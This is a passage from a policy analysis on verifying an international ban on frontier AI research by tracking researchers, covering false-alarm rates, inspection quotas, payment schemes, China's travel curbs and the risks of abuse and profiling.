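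Today a secret project needs both experts and chips. If AI agents could do the research alone, it would need only the chips and a copy of a capable model, and a list of experts would be much less useful for monitoring. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, but that monitoring them closely raises fewer moral and legal objections.

### How false alarms grow with the list

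Suppose ten people on the list are working in secret, and a yearly interview and review of job records catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. This check would find nine of the ten however long the list is, but a longer list would produce more false alarms.

The staffing figures in the table are based on invented but plausible workloads. Checking each person on the list takes five staff-days a year, which covers a day's interview by two people and three days of preparation and writing up. Each alarm takes 60 staff-days, or three people for four weeks. Each staff member works 200 days a year.

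| People on the list | Who they might be | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Leaders and the most valued contributors | 9 | 10 | 48% | 30 |
| 5,000 | Technical staff of the top AI companies | 9 | 50 | 15% | 140 |
| 30,000 | Authors at one top conference, plus neuroscientists who can train models | 9 | 300 | 3% | 840 |
| 300,000 | Everyone capable of the work, by Sam Altman's higher guess | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 8,400 |

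In a pool of 1,000 people, about half the alarms would be real, and a small office could investigate all of them. In a pool of 30,000, investigators would clear about 33 innocent people for each guilty one. In a pool of 300,000, the monitoring agency would need slightly more staff than OpenAI planned to have at the end of 2026.

At $150,000 per employee, the largest agency would cost about $1.3 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Hiring would be a bigger obstacle than money, because the agency would need 8,400 people who could tell a banned experiment from a permitted one, and many who can would be on the list themselves. In addition, 3,000 innocent people would face investigation each year.

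The assumed accuracy may also be too generous. Nobody has measured how well an interview can detect secret AI research. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening. Scher ranks them near the bottom of his methods for finding secret projects. If the check wrongly flagged 5% of people instead of 1%, checking the list of 30,000 would produce 1,500 false alarms.

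A second check could remove most of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, checking the list of 30,000 twice would leave eight real alarms and three false ones. In practice, however, checks tend to make the same mistakes. For example, someone whose employer is legally secretive would look suspicious in both the job records and the interview.

Looking for projects instead of individuals also helps, because if the ten people work together, inspectors need to catch only one of them. A stricter check that caught just 30% of violators would still have a 97% chance of flagging at least one of the ten, as long as its misses were independent. If it also cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%, screening the list of 30,000 would produce about 33 alarms, three of them real. But ten people working separately would mostly escape, and so might ten members of a state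 project who had all had the same coaching.

There could be many more than ten violators. Scher guesses informally that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. If that meant 50 to 500 people on a list of 5,000, the check would find 45 to 450 of them, with about 50 false alarms in either case. Each alarm is more likely to be correct when more people cheat. But with 500 violators the check would miss 50, more than the 30 staff Arcee needed to train Trinity Large.

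### Responding to an alarm

The draft treaty allows a challenge inspection for serious suspicions, and the country concerned must let inspectors into the site within 24 hours. While they wait, other countries may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. If alarms were split evenly between the United States and China, the 40 inspections allowed in the two countries would cover all 19 alarms from the list of 1,000, but only about one in eight from the list of 30,000.

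Most alarms wouldn't need an inspection. Investigators would usually try a second interview or a search warrant first. Scher thinks searches can work because researchers like to write down their ideas and results. Searches also protect the innocent better than interviews do, since finding no code or notes gives an investigator a reason to close the case.

Politics could limit inspections more than the quota does. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues requires consensus on its Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request inspections that the inspected country cannot refuse, but no country has ever requested one.

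### Paying weapons scientists to stay in peaceful work

The closest precedent for tracking researchers' jobs is the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to reduce the risk that Soviet nuclear scientists would help other countries build weapons. It grew out of the Nunn–Lugar programme of 1991, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons of mass destruction. The centre kept scientists employed on peaceful work and in touch with colleagues abroad. MIRI's *Summary* of its treaty presents the centre as a model for Article IX. Such a scheme makes monitoring easier because whoever pays scientists' salaries knows where they work.

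A 1992 US law also offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology. A 1949 law lets the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families. The 750 visas would cover all 650 or so of David Luan's leaders and most valued contributors, but only 15% of 5,000 technical staff.

An equivalent centre for AI would cost far more per person. Paying 5,000 people $350,000 a year, the bottom of Anthropic's range for staff software engineers, would cost $1.75 billion a year, and paying 30,000 would cost $10.5 billion. Even then, someone running a secret project could outbid the centre for a few people, as Meta outbid rival labs in 2025. Weapons scientists needed uranium or plutonium as well as an employer, whereas a researcher with an algorithm that needs little compute might need only a few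 chips. Nobody can count how many weapons scientists would have sold their knowledge without their centre, so its record is weak evidence of how well a payment scheme for AI researchers would work.

### China's limits on travel

China already monitors some of its AI researchers, though it does so to keep their skills in the country. For years it has restricted foreign travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. In 2025 it told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and some engineers at private companies had to report their travel plans.

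In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to go abroad. According to the story, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the authorities were choosing founders, researchers and executives for their individual importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. Bloomberg's anonymous sources didn't say how many people were affected. The authorities had also reportedly barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its $2 billion sale to Meta.

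The rules became stricter in September. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that new regulations on 15 September allowed exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security. On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary, adds that Beijing plans to lengthen the list over time. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) notes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* that the system requires approval and is not a complete ban, and that it is unclear whether the same standard applies to every family.

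China's controls show that a determined government can pick out individual AI researchers at private companies and control their movements, even when the work has spread well beyond state institutions. This does not show that it could find a secret project, which is the harder part of what MIRI wants. The controls also grew quickly. Some engineers went from reporting their trips to needing permission, and the rules reached some families about four months after the press first reported the permission system.

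The controls could also shrink the pool they are meant to protect. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may now go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to be put on the list. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that returns to China "might be one way journeys". Chinese researchers overseas who were thinking of going home may therefore decide to stay abroad.

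### People off the list or outside the treaty

The ten violators in the false-alarm example were all on the list, but a capable person nobody has heard of would not be. Scher replies that the list is only one of many methods. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and payments, and could read what researchers publish, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does with nuclear science. Some people who broke the rules out of conviction would publish their results or organise events, which would make them easy to find. But if they published an algorithm that anyone could use, finding them afterwards would be too late to stop others from using it.

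People on the list could move to a country that hadn't signed. MIRI's team takes this seriously because so few people can advance the frontier that a handful of emigrants could greatly strengthen a project elsewhere. Under its proposal, the ban would still apply to people abroad, so anyone who moved to do banned research would risk arrest. Member countries would also discourage sensitive staff from visiting hostile states, pay former AI developers to do safer research, and deny chips to countries outside the agreement.

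The threat of arrest does little to deter someone who never plans to come home. In the earlier illustration, a frontier project needed 10 leaders and 50 contributors, or 1.2% of a list of 5,000. A scheme that kept 98% of those people at home would still let 100 leave, which could be enough if they had the right mix of skills. Denying emigrants chips would work better, because 60 people could not train a frontier model of today's kind without thousands of chips. But this would offer little protection if a brain-like algorithm could run on ten chips.

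### Research on toy models

Byrnes doubts that current efforts to delay AGI help, because rules about giant data centres don't affect the toy-model research that he expects to lead to it. A regulator who wanted to restrict this research would also struggle to recognise it, because a small model of how the cortex learns looks like ordinary neuroscience and its authors may sincerely present it as safety research.

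The draft treaty tries to cover this work by forbidding people to fund, teach, publish or supervise banned research. Scher's methods include registering research plans in advance and checking papers before publication, though he concedes that it is hard to predict what research will lead to. The best argument for the ban is that it doesn't need to catch everyone. Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so dangerous work would lose most of its money and staff once it became illegal.

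In the earlier example of 500 searchers and an average wait of 15 years, a ban that left 10% of them at work would increase the wait to 150 years. But the people who kept working would be the most committed, and possibly the most able. If each were five times as likely to succeed as the average searcher before the ban, the wait would be 30 years, still twice as long as without the ban. Byrnes's point therefore weakens the case for such a ban but does not defeat it.

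Monitoring this research could also spread the algorithm that inspectors are looking for. Inspectors who found it would have to understand it well enough to report it, and both the American and Chinese governments would see their reports. Each government would then know how to build the AI on so few chips that the other could not find them.

### Abuse by governments and harm to researchers

A government could use a register of researchers' jobs and movements against its critics. Scher warns that his methods could serve political repression, suppress legitimate research and leak secrets. He considers whistleblowing channels low-risk, but says some other methods would need extremely careful safeguards.

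Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because they expect that without a treaty a private company would build superintelligence and one to ten people would control it. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear plants, restricts nuclear publications and conducts extensive surveillance. Joint control by several countries, narrow powers and openness about how officials use them would reduce the risk. Anyone who shares their forecast should find the argument about the alternative persuasive. For someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, the register has definite drawbacks and a doubtful benefit. An authoritarian state could also join the treaty and use its own list for other purposes.

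Monitoring would put scientific freedom at risk even if no official acted in bad faith. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish how a hydrogen bomb works. Checking papers before publication would not take many people. At one day per paper, the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would need about 108 full-time reviewers. The greater harm would come from delays, and from researchers avoiding any topic close to what is restricted.

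Defenders can point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists are more likely to accept limits they helped draw up. AI research is harder to limit this way because many of the people affected work for companies that stand to earn billions from it.

The harm would fall on some people more than others. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, in which 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Prosecutors had indicted several Chinese researchers in the preceding years, and many of the cases collapsed. Some engineers and researchers said customs officers had seized and searched their devices, or those of friends and colleagues.

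False alarms could repeat this on a larger scale. Suppose 10,000 people on the list work in the United States and 3,500 of them took their first degree in China, roughly their share at NeurIPS. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of everyone, 35 of the 100 false alarms would fall on Chinese graduates. If officials treated trips to China or relatives there as suspicious, and so wrongly flagged 3% of Chinese graduates but still 1% of everyone else, 105 of the 170 false alarms would fall on Chinese graduates.

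Checks on what people do, such as automated code review, would avoid much of this because they need no information about where anyone comes from. But they work only at organisations that have declared themselves. To find secret projects, governments would rely more on intelligence about contacts and travel, where a person's background is most likely to count against them. Despite such suspicion, few of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed left the United States. A register would be more likely to deter students still in China, and there are already signs that fewer are coming to the United States.
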